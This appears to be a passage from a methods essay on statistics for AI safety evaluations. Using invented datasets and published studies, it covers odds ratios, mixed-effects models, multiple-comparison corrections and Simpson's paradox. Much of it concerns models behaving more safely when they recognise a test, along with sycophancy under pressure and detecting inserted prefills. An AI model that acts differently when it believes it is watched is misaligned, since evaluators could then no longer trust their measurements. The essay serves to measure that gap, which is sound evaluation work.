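Whether a gap "varies by category" can therefore depend on the scale. Two categories with the same odds ratio will show different gaps in points if their baselines differ, so an analyst working in points would report variation that one working in log-odds would not. Both would be correct, but points are more useful to a reader who wants to know how many more unsafe runs to expect in deployment. The direction of an effect doesn't depend on the scale, since an odds ratio above 1 always means a positive gap.

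Odds ratios have a second peculiarity, called *non-collapsibility*. Suppose two categories of equal size have unsafe rates of 10% and 90% under the test cue, and the deployment-like prompt multiplies the odds by 4 in each.

| | Test cue | Deployment-like | Odds ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 10% | 30.8% | 4 | +20.8 |
| Category B | 90% | 97.3% | 4 | +7.3 |
| Pooled | 50% | 64.0% | 1.78 | +14.0 |

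The pooled odds ratio is 1.78, although it is 4 in both categories. The pooled and category values differ because odds are a curved function of the rate, so the odds of an average rate differ from the average of the odds. Confounding is not the cause, because both prompts cover the same mix of items. Gaps in percentage points do average correctly, so the pooled gap of 14.0 is midway between the category gaps of 20.8 and 7.3.

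The same thing happens with items. In the invented dataset, an analyst can estimate the within-item odds ratio from the items that changed verdict, as 62/38, or 1.63. If half of the other 300 items were unsafe under both prompts, the overall rates would be 53% and 47%, with an odds ratio of only 1.27. The coefficient β₁ corresponds to the within-item odds ratio, so people who compare it with an odds ratio computed from published rates will often think one of them is wrong.

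Islam and colleagues warn that the odds ratio from a mixed-effects model can differ from the one calculated from the raw rates, and the difference in their data is large. The models' reasoning adopted the user's wrong answer in 56.9% of cases when the user simply stated it once, and in 24.6% when the user professed to be "absolutely convinced" of it. The odds ratio from these rates is about 4, but it is 14.6 in the mixed-effects model, which holds the item, dataset and language model fixed.

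Analysts can avoid most of the confusion by fitting the model in log-odds and reporting the results in percentage points. To convert, they use the fitted model to predict each item's unsafe rate under both prompts, subtract one rate from the other, and average the differences over the items.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has turned the approach into a software package, HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is a Bayesian framework for data in which repeated runs are nested within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional statistical tests ignore this structure and perform badly when each task costs so much to run that testers have fewer than 20 data points.

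The first scenario in HiBayES estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The model got about 47% of the coding items and 84% of the reasoning items right. Averaging over all items gives about 78%, mostly because there are so many more reasoning items. HiBayES estimates overall performance at roughly 65%, midway between the two domains. That may be the more sensible summary, but it follows from giving the domains equal weight, and a simple average of the two rates gives the same answer.

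Luettgau and colleagues also say that the conventional error bars are much narrower than those from HiBayES and invite overconfidence. But they compare conventional bars of one standard error with Bayesian intervals that cover 95%. With 1,257 items and a rate of 47%, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 44% to 50%, and the HiBayES interval runs from 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both intervals run from 83% to 85%. The example therefore doesn't show that conventional errors within a domain are too small.

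The second scenario compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning. In conventional t-tests, GPT-4o does better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a reading one. HiBayES gives the same result, with 95% intervals for DS-1000 of 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o, and for BoolQ of 75–78% and 80–83%. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter web summary, *HiBayES*, also describes the differences as similar to those from the conventional tests. This similarity is expected with 257 to 3,498 items per benchmark, since partial pooling has little noise to remove. The case for the method is stronger in small samples, which neither scenario tests.

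The prior is one choice in the paper that needs care if a safety team copies it. In the first scenario, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points around a rate of 50%, but the two domains differ by almost 1.8. Thousands of items were enough to outweigh the prior, but 50 items per category might not be, and the prior would then pull the category estimates much closer together than the data warrant.

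Critics often complain that priors are subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that explicit assumptions are open to scrutiny, and they recommend simulating data from the prior to check whether they look plausible. I think this reply works only if someone does examine the prior, and a default copied from a worked example is unlikely to get much scrutiny.

They also conclude that two models perform equivalently if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A noisy result has a wide interval that can easily contain another, so this rule makes equivalence easier to declare with less data. Testers who applied it to the two prompts could conclude that a test cue has no effect simply because they ran too few items. A safer approach is to choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as 2 points, and declare equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies between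 −2 and +2 points.

### Checking one method against the other

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixed-effects model and a clustered analysis to the same data. It studies *prefills*, text that evaluators insert into a conversation as though the language model had written it. If the language model can spot the insertion, a test that uses prefills may not measure its normal behaviour.

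Wang and colleagues used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. The inserted text argued for or against the model's usual answer, and was written either by the model itself or in another model's style. They recorded whether the model detected the insertion when asked and whether it resisted, meaning it moved away from the position in the inserted text.

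The study's main regression has a random intercept for each item. As a check, the regression was refitted without random effects and with errors clustered by item. The coefficients below are in log-odds and come from 19,543 trials with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Outcome and predictor | Mixed-effects model | Clustered by item |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: text opposes the model's preference | 0.59 | 0.55 |
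| Detection: another model's style | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Resistance: text opposes the model's preference | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Resistance: another model's style | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The two methods give closely similar results for detection. Both also show that models resist far more when the text opposes their preference, although the clustered coefficient is smaller, as expected from non-collapsibility. Their results differ on whether another model's style affects resistance. The mixed-effects interval, −0.08 to 0.18, includes zero, while the clustered analysis gives a p-value of 0.010.

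Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to correlation within items, which the random intercept accounts for, and they treat the mixed-effects result as primary. This explanation is doubtful because nearly every item appeared with both kinds of text, so differences between items should hardly affect the comparison. The clustered model also averages over items, which normally pulls a coefficient towards zero, but here its coefficient is larger than the mixed-effects one.

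A difference in coding seems more likely. According to the stated reference levels, both coefficients describe the effect of style when the text supports the model's preference. Resistance is rare in that case, so the estimate should be imprecise, and the clustered standard error of 0.18 is consistent with that. The mixed-effects standard error is only 0.07, which would fit much better with text that opposes the preference, where resistance is common. The clustered analysis also gives an effect close to zero for opposing text (0.47 plus an interaction of −0.43, or 0.04). If the two coefficients do describe different halves of the experiment, they don't conflict. Running both methods was still worthwhile, because a disagreement this large is a reason to check the specification before choosing between the results.

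The team also fitted a separate regression for each language model, because the effects varied so much between models that a single shared style effect would have described none of them well. Another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no visible effect for Gemini 3 Flash.

### When items differ more than conditions

Islam and colleagues' main analysis covers 13,548 responses to 388 items. Its fixed effects include the language model, the dataset, the type of pressure and whether the pressure came with the question or in a later turn. It has a random intercept for each item and no random slopes.

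The items account for 45% of the latent variance, which is the variation on the log-odds scale that remains after the fixed effects. This is 2.745 / (2.745 + 3.29), the same calculation that gave 0.11 for RefusalBench. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in on an average item, it would have a 16% chance on an item one standard deviation easier to resist and an 84% chance on an item one standard deviation harder to resist.

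Islam and colleagues use the 45% to justify choosing the mixed-effects model over an ordinary logistic regression. It is a good reason not to treat the responses as independent, but clustering the standard errors by item would also deal with that. A large variance in baselines is not evidence about whether the effect of pressure varies between items. Estimating that variation would require random slopes.

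For the four datasets, they instead fitted separate fixed coefficients for the effect of later-turn pressure, because a random slope would have been estimated from only four values. They found that later pressure made models give in more often on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, and less often on the other three. Fixed interactions like these are a sensible alternative when there are few categories, but they don't pool information across categories or provide an estimate for a category outside the list.

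Another interaction shows how an average can hide two real but opposite effects. When the pressure came with the question, claiming expertise was more effective than claiming that everyone agreed (odds ratio 1.47). When the pressure came in a later turn, the odds ratio was 0.49, so claiming consensus was more effective. Averaged over both settings, it was 0.85 (interval 0.68 to 1.06), which on its own would suggest little difference between the two tactics.

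All these comparisons call for caution because the main analysis used only one wording per type of pressure. In the check with four wordings, wordings of the same type had a standard deviation of 0.45 in log-odds, compared with 0.94 between types. Two sentences of the same type can therefore easily differ by a factor of 1.9 in odds through wording alone. Plain statements and claims of expertise remained the two most effective types across all the wordings, but professed certainty, the least effective in the main analysis, was no longer clearly below the rest. A safety team that writes only one test cue has the same problem, because its interval covers new items but not new wordings of the cue.

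### Distributional assumptions

The most common objection is that nobody knows whether category effects follow a normal distribution. This hardly matters for the overall gap in balanced data, because the 3.14-point error is calculated from only the variance of the eight gaps. The assumption matters more for individual categories, because it affects how far the regression pulls an extreme gap toward the average.

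Sometimes the data clearly contradict the assumed distribution of item rates. In the third HiBayES scenario, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, typically ten times each. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues replaced the usual binomial model with a *beta-binomial* one, which gives each task its own success rate from a distribution that can concentrate near 0% and 100%. The beta-binomial model fitted much better by a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Safety items may well show the same pattern, with a model always refusing some requests and never refusing others, so analysts should plot the item rates before choosing a distribution.

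The invented gaps also look more like two separate groups than draws from a single normal distribution, with the top three averaging +16 and the other five averaging zero. An analyst can add this grouping to the regression as a fixed effect for the type of category. The remaining variation within each group is then smaller than sampling noise alone would produce, so the model estimates zero spread and pools completely, giving each category its group's average. The estimate for lying to the user becomes +16 instead of +11.3, and the estimate for weapons becomes 0 instead of +2.2. These figures are trustworthy only if the analyst had a reason for the grouping before seeing the results. If the analyst got the idea from the table, the regression will seem to confirm a pattern that may be due to chance.

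### Shrinkage and the rare dangerous category

For safety work, the more serious objection is that partial pooling can hide the category that matters most. If the testers had added a ninth category with only 10 items, perhaps because the scenarios were expensive to build, they might have found a gap of +40 points. With the mean and spread estimated from the other eight categories, the shrinkage factor would be about 0.11 and the pooled estimate would be +9.7, which would not look unusual in the pooled table.

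The standard defence is that pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average. With 10 items, a raw gap of +40 has a standard error of nearly 16 points, and in most categories that look this extreme, much of the gap is due to luck. But average accuracy across categories is the wrong criterion if missing one dangerous category is far worse than investigating several harmless ones. The defence also assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst had no reason to expect the new category to differ from the others. Scenarios that are expensive to build are often elaborate and high-stakes, so the analyst may have good reason to expect them to differ.

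Reporting the probability that a gap exceeds some limit, instead of a single pooled figure, is of limited help. Under the normal model, the probability that the ninth category's true gap exceeds 20 points is only about 4%, because the assumption that pulls the estimate towards the average also makes large gaps improbable. A distribution with heavier tails gives real outliers more probability, but eight or nine categories are too few to determine how heavy the tails should be.

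The simplest safeguard is to print the raw gap and the number of items beside every pooled estimate, and to test further whenever the raw gap is large, whatever the pooled estimate is. Pooling shrinks the gap less as data accumulate. With 500 items in the ninth category, the shrinkage factor would be 0.86, and if the gap were still +40, it would shrink only to about +35.

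## The case for testing each category with correction for multiple tests

Partial pooling is unattractive to someone who has to decide about one behaviour. A developer might delay a release because of the weapons results, or add monitoring because the model lies to users, and neither decision depends on the average over eight categories. Some analysts therefore test each category separately, using only that category's items and assuming nothing about the others. They then correct for multiple tests, because when there are many categories, at least one result will often look striking by chance.

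If the cue has no effect in any category, a single test at the 5% level produces a false finding 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With eight tests, it is 34%. *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) gives both figures, the second for an eight-site trial of early support for premature infants.

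### Error rates and corrections

A *family* is the set of tests that an analyst corrects together. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of declared findings that are false, where the share counts as zero if no findings are declared.

The difference matters most in large studies. An analyst who reports 100 findings and controls the family-wise error rate at 5% can be fairly confident that all 100 are real. If the analyst controls the false discovery rate at 5% instead, they should expect about five to be false. Family-wise control suits a finding that would stop a release by itself, while false discovery rate control suits a list of behaviours to investigate further.

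Three corrections are in common use. The first two control the family-wise error rate and the last controls the false discovery rate, here at 5% for m tests:

- *Bonferroni*: multiply every p-value by m. A result is a finding if the product is at most 0.05.
- *Holm*: sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and stop at the first product above 0.05. Every result before that point is a finding.
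- *Benjamini-Hochberg*: sort the p-values and compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05 / m. Find the largest k that passes. The k smallest p-values are all findings, even if some of them missed their own limit.

Bonferroni does not assume independent tests, though Gelman and colleagues write that it implicitly does. It relies only on the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. Holm gives the same protection and never yields fewer significant results, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

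With Benjamini-Hochberg, the p-value threshold for one result depends on how many others pass. Nayan and colleagues compared 37 models in pairs on how well they could tell test transcripts from real ones. Of the 666 comparisons, 381 remained significant after this correction, so the effective threshold was about 0.029, compared with 0.000075 under Bonferroni.

### No category survives

An analyst can run an exact test on the items that changed verdict in each category of the invented evaluation, using the same test as for the overall split of 62 to 38.

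| Category | Split | Exact p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the user | 12 to 2 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hiding errors | 11 to 3 | 0.057 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Leaking data | 10 to 4 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Fraud | 7 to 5 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 6 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 6 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 5 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
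| Weapons | 5 to 7 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns hold adjusted p-values, which the analyst compares with 0.05. The uncorrected p-value for lying to the user is below 0.05, but no category stays below it after any of the corrections, and the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.10. Yet the simple overall test, which treats the items as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

These results don't conflict. The overall test tests one hypothesis using all 100 items that changed verdict, whereas each category's test has only 11 to 14. Three categories that shift in the same direction can together give good evidence of an effect somewhere, even if none is convincing alone.

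The result for lying to the user is also close. If one more item had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to 1 and the adjusted p-value 0.015. With 14 changed items, no p-value between that result and the observed one is possible. An analyst who used the normal formula, with its standard error of 7 points, instead of the exact test would get a p-value of 0.004, or 0.03 after adjustment, and would declare a finding. The exact test is safer because a corrected threshold lies far out in the tail, where the normal approximation is least reliable in small samples.

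Exact tests, by contrast, are too conservative. Changed items can only split in whole numbers, so a category with 14 of them gives a false alarm only 1.3% of the time at the nominal 5% level. Across the eight categories, the probability of at least one false finding is about 17% without correction and just under 1% with Bonferroni, compared with nominal rates of 34% and 5%. A permutation correction is less conservative. The analyst randomly reassigns the direction of each changed item many times and records how often the smallest p-value across all eight categories is 0.013 or less. This happens about 8% of the time, so the adjusted p-value falls from 0.10 with Bonferroni to 0.08, which is still not significant at the 5% level.

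### What the protection costs

Correction makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the true gap for lying is 20 points, with changed items splitting 12 to 2 on average. Another test with 14 changed items would detect the gap 68% of the time without correction and 39% with Bonferroni.

Testing more items would make up for the power lost to correction. To detect a true gap of 10 points 80% of the time, with 28% of items changing verdict, testers would need about 210 items per category for uncorrected tests and about 345 with Bonferroni correction for eight categories, compared with the 50 in the invented evaluation.

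Finding no significant difference in any category after correction therefore doesn't mean there is no effect. For weapons, the observed gap of −4 points has an approximate 95% interval of −18 to +10. The non-significant result is not evidence of safety on weapons, because the model could well be 10 points less safe in deployment than in the test.

Testers who consider a missed gap worse than a false alarm can screen at a looser level, then retest the flagged categories with new items. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 20%, the gap for lying to the user would be significant, and at 25% the gap for hiding errors would be too. Testers have to choose the level before they see the table, or the correction won't protect against false alarms.

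### 140 tests, scored in two ways

The framing experiment by Nayan and colleagues is a much larger example, with tests split by model and framing instead of category. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, in the original wording and in four reframings. For each model, they compared each reframing with the original, prompt by prompt, using McNemar's test, which also relies on the answers whose verdict changes. They ran 140 tests and controlled the false discovery rate at 5%.

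When an LLM judge scored the answers, 21 of the 140 effects were significant, compared with only one under keyword scoring. In the judge's scores, notes saying the situation was real or graded lowered compliance by as much as 44 points in one model. A "hypothetical situation" framing raised it by 30 points for Qwen2-7B, even though average compliance across the 35 models hardly moved. Reporting only the average would have hidden this effect, which is a good argument for separate tests.

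The 21 findings passed correction with a false discovery rate of 5%, so about one of them should be false. If no reframing had any effect, 140 uncorrected tests would give seven false findings on average, but subtracting seven from 21 would underestimate how many are real because the 21 were already corrected. The results under keyword scoring were also corrected, so a single finding there is not oddly low compared with seven.

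This reading needs some caution because the tests are not independent. All four tests of a model use the same answers to the original wording as their baseline. If those answers happened to be unusually compliant, all four reframings would seem to lower compliance. The models also share prompts, and some are close relatives, such as one Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off. The expected number of uncorrected false findings is still seven, but dependence makes them tend to occur together, so the count varies more. With independent tests, the count would have a standard deviation of 2.6. If the four tests of each model always agreed, it would be 5.2.

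Benjamini-Hochberg is proven to control the false discovery rate for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) supplied a version for any dependence, which divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With 140 tests in one family, the limits become 5.5 times smaller, and some of the 21 might then fail.

The choice of scorer had a far larger effect than any of this. The keyword method and the judge gave almost the same average compliance for the original wording, but for the "real situation" framing the keyword method gave 17.3% and the judge 12.2%. Keyword scoring can easily miss an answer that avoids the request without using a standard refusal phrase, so the judge's figure is more plausible. But if the judge saw the framing, it might have graded the same answer differently because of it.

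Nayan and colleagues point to a control with 120 harmless prompts, in which compliance differed by at most 0.8 points between byte-identical versions. This is good evidence that the testing software adds little noise. The control can't show whether the judge scores answers to differently framed harmful requests consistently. Only human labels on answers where the scorers disagree would settle that.

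Some of the other 119 tests may have missed real effects. The judge scored 19,775 responses, or 113 for each model and wording on average. If a fifth of the answers changed verdict between two wordings, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points. With all 140 tests in one family and 21 findings, a difference would need to be about 11 points to remain significant after correction. The average drop under the "real situation" framing was 5.8 points, so many models could have dropped by about that much without appearing among the 21.

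### Who defines the family

Corrections depend on the number of tests in the family, and no formula determines which tests belong there. If the testers in the invented evaluation had decided in advance that their main family was lying, hiding errors and leaking data, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for lying would be 0.039, which is significant at the 0.05 level. With four tests in the family, it would be 0.052 and no longer significant.

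Suppose instead that the same evaluation covered 35 models, with all 280 tests in one family. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.00018, which a category with 14 changed items could reach only if they split 14 to 0. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the same result for lying could pass if 72 of the other results had p-values at least as small, so the conclusion about this model would depend on evidence about other models.

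*Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. It used 100 "ladders", each a statement in seven versions from least to most desirable, and tested whether a version's place on its ladder helped to predict a model's choices. The paper treated each model's 100 tests as a separate family and applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each of the 16 families. Overall, 95.1% of the tests passed. With so many passing, the effective p-value limit is close to 0.05 whether each model has its own family or all models share one. The choice of family therefore hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when few tests pass, which is more common in safety tables.

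The best guide is the claim that the analyst wants to make:

- A decision about releasing one model calls for a family of that model's categories.
- "Some models behave worse on weapons in deployment" calls for a family of all the models' weapons tests.
- A count such as "21 of 140 effects" calls for the whole study.

Controlling the false discovery rate across a whole study also doesn't control it within each category. If a study declared 60 findings in fraud and three in weapons, all three weapons findings could be false while the overall share of false findings stayed below 5%. A team that cares most about weapons should therefore correct the weapons tests separately, and say so before running them.

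### The reply that partial pooling is enough

Gelman and colleagues reject the premise of all these corrections because they doubt that real effects are ever exactly zero. They therefore see little value in limiting false claims that an effect exists, and worry more about claiming the wrong sign (which they call a Type S error) or a badly wrong size (a Type M error). Corrections leave each estimate unchanged and widen its interval. A mixed-effects model (which they call a multilevel model) instead shrinks the differences between estimates, and shrinks them most when they look like noise, which is when multiple comparisons are most dangerous.

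They support this with simulations based on eight schools that tried coaching for a college entrance test. True effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in each school's estimate was two to four times as large. Uncorrected tests gave at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and the multilevel model did so in 5%. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign with the uncorrected tests, compared with 89% with the model.

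The simulations are a strong argument against leaving the tests uncorrected, but weaker evidence against correction, because they include no corrected tests for comparison. They also draw the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Gelman's later restatement, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), makes explicit that the calculations assume the prior and the data model are correct.

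Partial pooling also isn't simply a better correction, because it can produce more findings than uncorrected testing. If the spread between categories in the invented dataset really is 5.5 points, the pooled gap for lying to the user is 11.3 points with a standard error of 4.7. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 21, and the interval for hiding errors runs from about 0.5 to 19. Both exclude zero, so pooling yields two findings, while uncorrected testing yields one and corrected testing none. Pooling yields more because the positive average counts as evidence that each category's gap is positive.

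The infant trial showed a similar pattern when Gelman and colleagues split its results by birth weight. None of the pooled intervals came close to zero, while four of the Bonferroni intervals included it. Pooling treats each group's results as evidence about the other groups. That is reasonable when eight sites run the same programme, but it is much less clear that test results on lying to users are evidence about results on weapons.

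Gelman and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that outcomes from several disparate domains may need more effort to model suitably. Their model treats effects as *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody has a prior reason to expect one to be larger than another. Categories of harm often look more like disparate outcomes than like sites of one trial, and an analyst who expects test cues to matter most for deception already has a reason to treat the categories differently.

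They also accept that correction can make sense when effects are very close to zero. Their example is a claim that very attractive parents are more likely to have daughters (52%, against 44% for other parents). The reported p-value was 0.015, but they count 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. Safety data can easily contain effects this small. A model that refuses every weapons request under both prompts has a gap of zero, and a study of many models may include many such gaps.

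Finally, a multilevel model can account only for the comparisons included in it. Gelman (2014, *In one of life's horrible ironies*) noted that he now spent much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons, and listed a paper with Eric Loken on how the problem arises even when researchers test a single hypothesis stated in advance. If different results would have led an analyst to group the categories differently or use another judge, the analyst has made more comparisons than the table contains. Gelman (2017) still recommends modelling all the comparisons together over picking a few and adjusting their p-values, but that is hard to do if nobody can list them all.

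### When an automated auditor chooses the hypotheses

Such a list of hypotheses is especially hard to write for an automated auditor, a language model that questions a target model, guesses at patterns in its behaviour and chooses the next questions based on the answers. The number of hypotheses isn't known in advance, and the answers that suggest a pattern may also be used as evidence for it.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such auditors are wrong. They ran five kinds of auditor that declare patterns on their own judgment, without a statistical test. They then tried to replicate each declared pattern with 100 new queries and used the resulting p-values to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of declared patterns that are false. The estimates ranged from about 0.4 to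 0.95, depending on the method.

The first remedy is to use half of the auditor's queries to look for patterns and the other half to test those patterns on new answers. The auditor then converts each p-value from these tests into an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the pattern doesn't exist. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. The auditor can multiply e-values from successive rounds of testing, as a gambler reinvests winnings, but multiplying p-values this way isn't valid.

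The *eBH* procedure, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, sorts them from largest to smallest. For K hypotheses and a target rate α, it declares the k largest to be findings, where k is the largest number for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

The guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, but eBH has less power and reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues convert p-values to e-values with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, the p-value of 0.013 for lying in the invented dataset becomes an e-value of about 4.4. That is far below the 160 needed for a single finding with eight hypotheses and a 5% target, which is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.00001. Madras and colleagues use a less demanding "boosted" version, but it still gives up power in exchange for the guarantee.

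The basic method also makes the auditor fix the maximum number of hypotheses before it starts. If it allows for 100 and tests 20, the threshold is five times higher than necessary. Their new method, DISCO, uses the number that the auditor actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it restricts what the auditor can do:

- It stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a limit or after a fixed number of rounds, 50 and three respectively in the main experiments.
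- When choosing what to test next, the auditor sees only a coarse band for each e-value, not the target's answers.

The proof also assumes that p-values have a known distribution when there is no pattern, and that each answer depends only on its own prompt. An agent that remembers earlier conversations would break the second assumption.

With a 10% target, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with a guarantee, and its measured false discovery rate stayed within the target. For the version used in the experiments, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 97%. The five tasks were far from safety testing, and included whether a model writes longer recipes in French than in English and which colours of cat it draws. Patterns such as deception are harder to define and score, so the rates could be quite different for them. Madras and colleagues add that a pattern may not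 hold for prompts generated differently from the auditor's, and they leave open how to allow data reuse or changes to a hypothesis during the search.

Human analysts can copy the simplest part of this work, which is to test a pattern on data that did not suggest it. In the invented evaluation, the testers could use the table only to choose a category, such as lying to the user, and then write new items for that category alone. A single test on the new items would need no correction for multiple tests. They should not base the number of new items on the observed gap of 20 points, because the largest of eight observed gaps tends to exaggerate the true gap. About 50 new items would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points, but they would need about 165 for the same chance if the true gap is closer to the pooled estimate of 11.3 points.

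## The case for fixing the mix of categories first: Simpson's paradox

Clustered errors, mixed-effects models and corrected tests treat uncertainty differently, but in the analyses so far every item appeared under both prompts, so both sides of the comparison contained the same categories in the same proportions. Analysts who want to fix the mix first point out that many comparisons lack this property. If the two sides have a different mix of categories, error bars don't correct for the difference, and more data would only narrow the error bar around the wrong number.

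Comparisons by measured awareness are especially prone to Simpson's paradox, because testers choose the prompt for each run but can't choose whether the model recognises the test. A second invented example has 2,000 runs of one model, half chat requests and half agentic scenarios, in which the model carries out a task with tools. A run counts as aware if the model says it is being tested.

| | Unsafe, unaware runs | Unsafe, aware runs | Unaware minus aware (points) |
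|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | +5 |
| Agentic scenarios | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | +10 |
| Pooled | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | −22.5 |

In both categories, the model behaves more safely when it says it is being tested, but in the pooled figures it seems to behave far less safely. If the runs are independent, the pooled difference has a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from −26.2 to −18.8, so the difference looks like very strong evidence. Clustering the errors would change the width of that interval but leave its centre at −22.5.

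This is *Simpson's paradox*, a comparison that has one sign in every category and the opposite sign when the categories are pooled.

### Where the reversal comes from

A pooled rate is a weighted average of category rates, and each side of the comparison supplies its own weights. Nine tenths of the unaware runs are chat requests, while nine tenths of the aware runs are agentic:

Unaware: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%

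Aware: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%

The unaware rate comes mostly from chat requests and the aware rate mostly from agentic scenarios. The pooled comparison therefore mostly compares chat requests with agentic scenarios, which differ a great deal regardless of test awareness.

An analyst can split the pooled difference exactly into a part due to behaviour and a part due to the mix:

pooled difference = Σ w̄_c (p_c − q_c) + Σ (w_c − v_c) m_c

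Here p_c and q_c are the unsafe rates in category c for unaware and aware runs, w_c and v_c are the category's shares of all unaware and all aware runs, w̄_c is the average of w_c and v_c, and m_c is the average of p_c and q_c. The behaviour part is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10, or +7.5 points. The mix part is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.8 × 45, or −30 points. The total is −22.5 points.

A reversal can occur only if the category is associated with both the outcome and the side of the comparison, as Lindley and Novick (1979) showed mathematically in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*. An imbalance smaller than nine to one can be enough. With the same category rates, a split of 60% to 40% would make both pooled rates 26%, so the pooled difference would be zero. Any more lopsided split would reverse the sign.

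Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, cites a calculation by Pavlides and Perlman that about 1 in 60 tables of this shape would show a reversal if all possible tables were equally likely. This low rate offers little reassurance for safety testing, where the tables are not random. Souly and colleagues found that models recognise tests more easily in sabotage scenarios than in everyday coding. If sabotage scenarios also give a model more opportunity to do harm, the category is associated with both test awareness and the unsafe rate.

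### Standardisation

*Standardisation* means averaging the category results using the same category weights for the unaware and aware rates. With equal weights for chat and agentic runs, the unaware rate is (10 + 50) / 2, or 30%, and the aware rate is (5 + 40) / 2, or 22.5%. The difference is +7.5 points, and it is also positive within each category.

Demographers standardise death rates by age for this reason. In *When Numbers Mislead Us*, Charpentier (2025) describes a comparison in which women in Sweden had a lower death rate than women in Costa Rica at every age, but a higher overall rate (9.29 against 8.12 per thousand) because Sweden had an older population.

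The analyst chooses the weights. With 90% chat requests, the standardised rates are 14% and 8.5%, and with 90% agentic scenarios they are 46% and 36.5%. The rates change a lot, but the difference stays between 5 and 10 points. If the difference has the same sign in every category, the weights affect only the size of the overall difference, but if the sign varies across categories, they can also determine the overall sign. An analyst should therefore specify the target mix before seeing the results.

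Standardisation also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the 7.5-point difference is 2.9 points, 1.5 times that of the pooled difference, and the 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 13.2. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 100 unaware agentic runs, because they now count for half of the unaware rate. If the model had recognised the test in every agentic run, standardisation would be impossible, because there would be no unaware agentic rate to average. The analyst could then compare aware and unaware results only within chat requests.

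### Why a matched design is safe

If both conditions have the same category weights, w_c equals v_c and the mix part of the equation vanishes. What remains is

pooled difference = Σ w_c (p_c − q_c)

which is a weighted mean of the category differences. It can't be larger than the largest of them or smaller than the smallest, so it can't be negative if they are all positive.

Simpson's paradox therefore can't affect the 6-point gap in the main invented dataset, because it is the plain mean of the eight category gaps. Other weights would change the gap, but only within the range from −4 to +20. Lying, hiding errors and leaking data have an average gap of +16, and the other five categories average zero. If those three made up 5% of the requests in real use, the overall gap would be 0.8 points, and if they made up 80%, it would be 12.8, assuming requests were spread evenly within each group.

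*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a more general version, called the "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. Under that condition, pooling can't reverse the direction of an effect that is the same in every category, whatever scale is used. A pooled odds ratio still isn't generally an average of the category odds ratios, so it can lie outside their range, but if they are all on one side of 1, it will be too.

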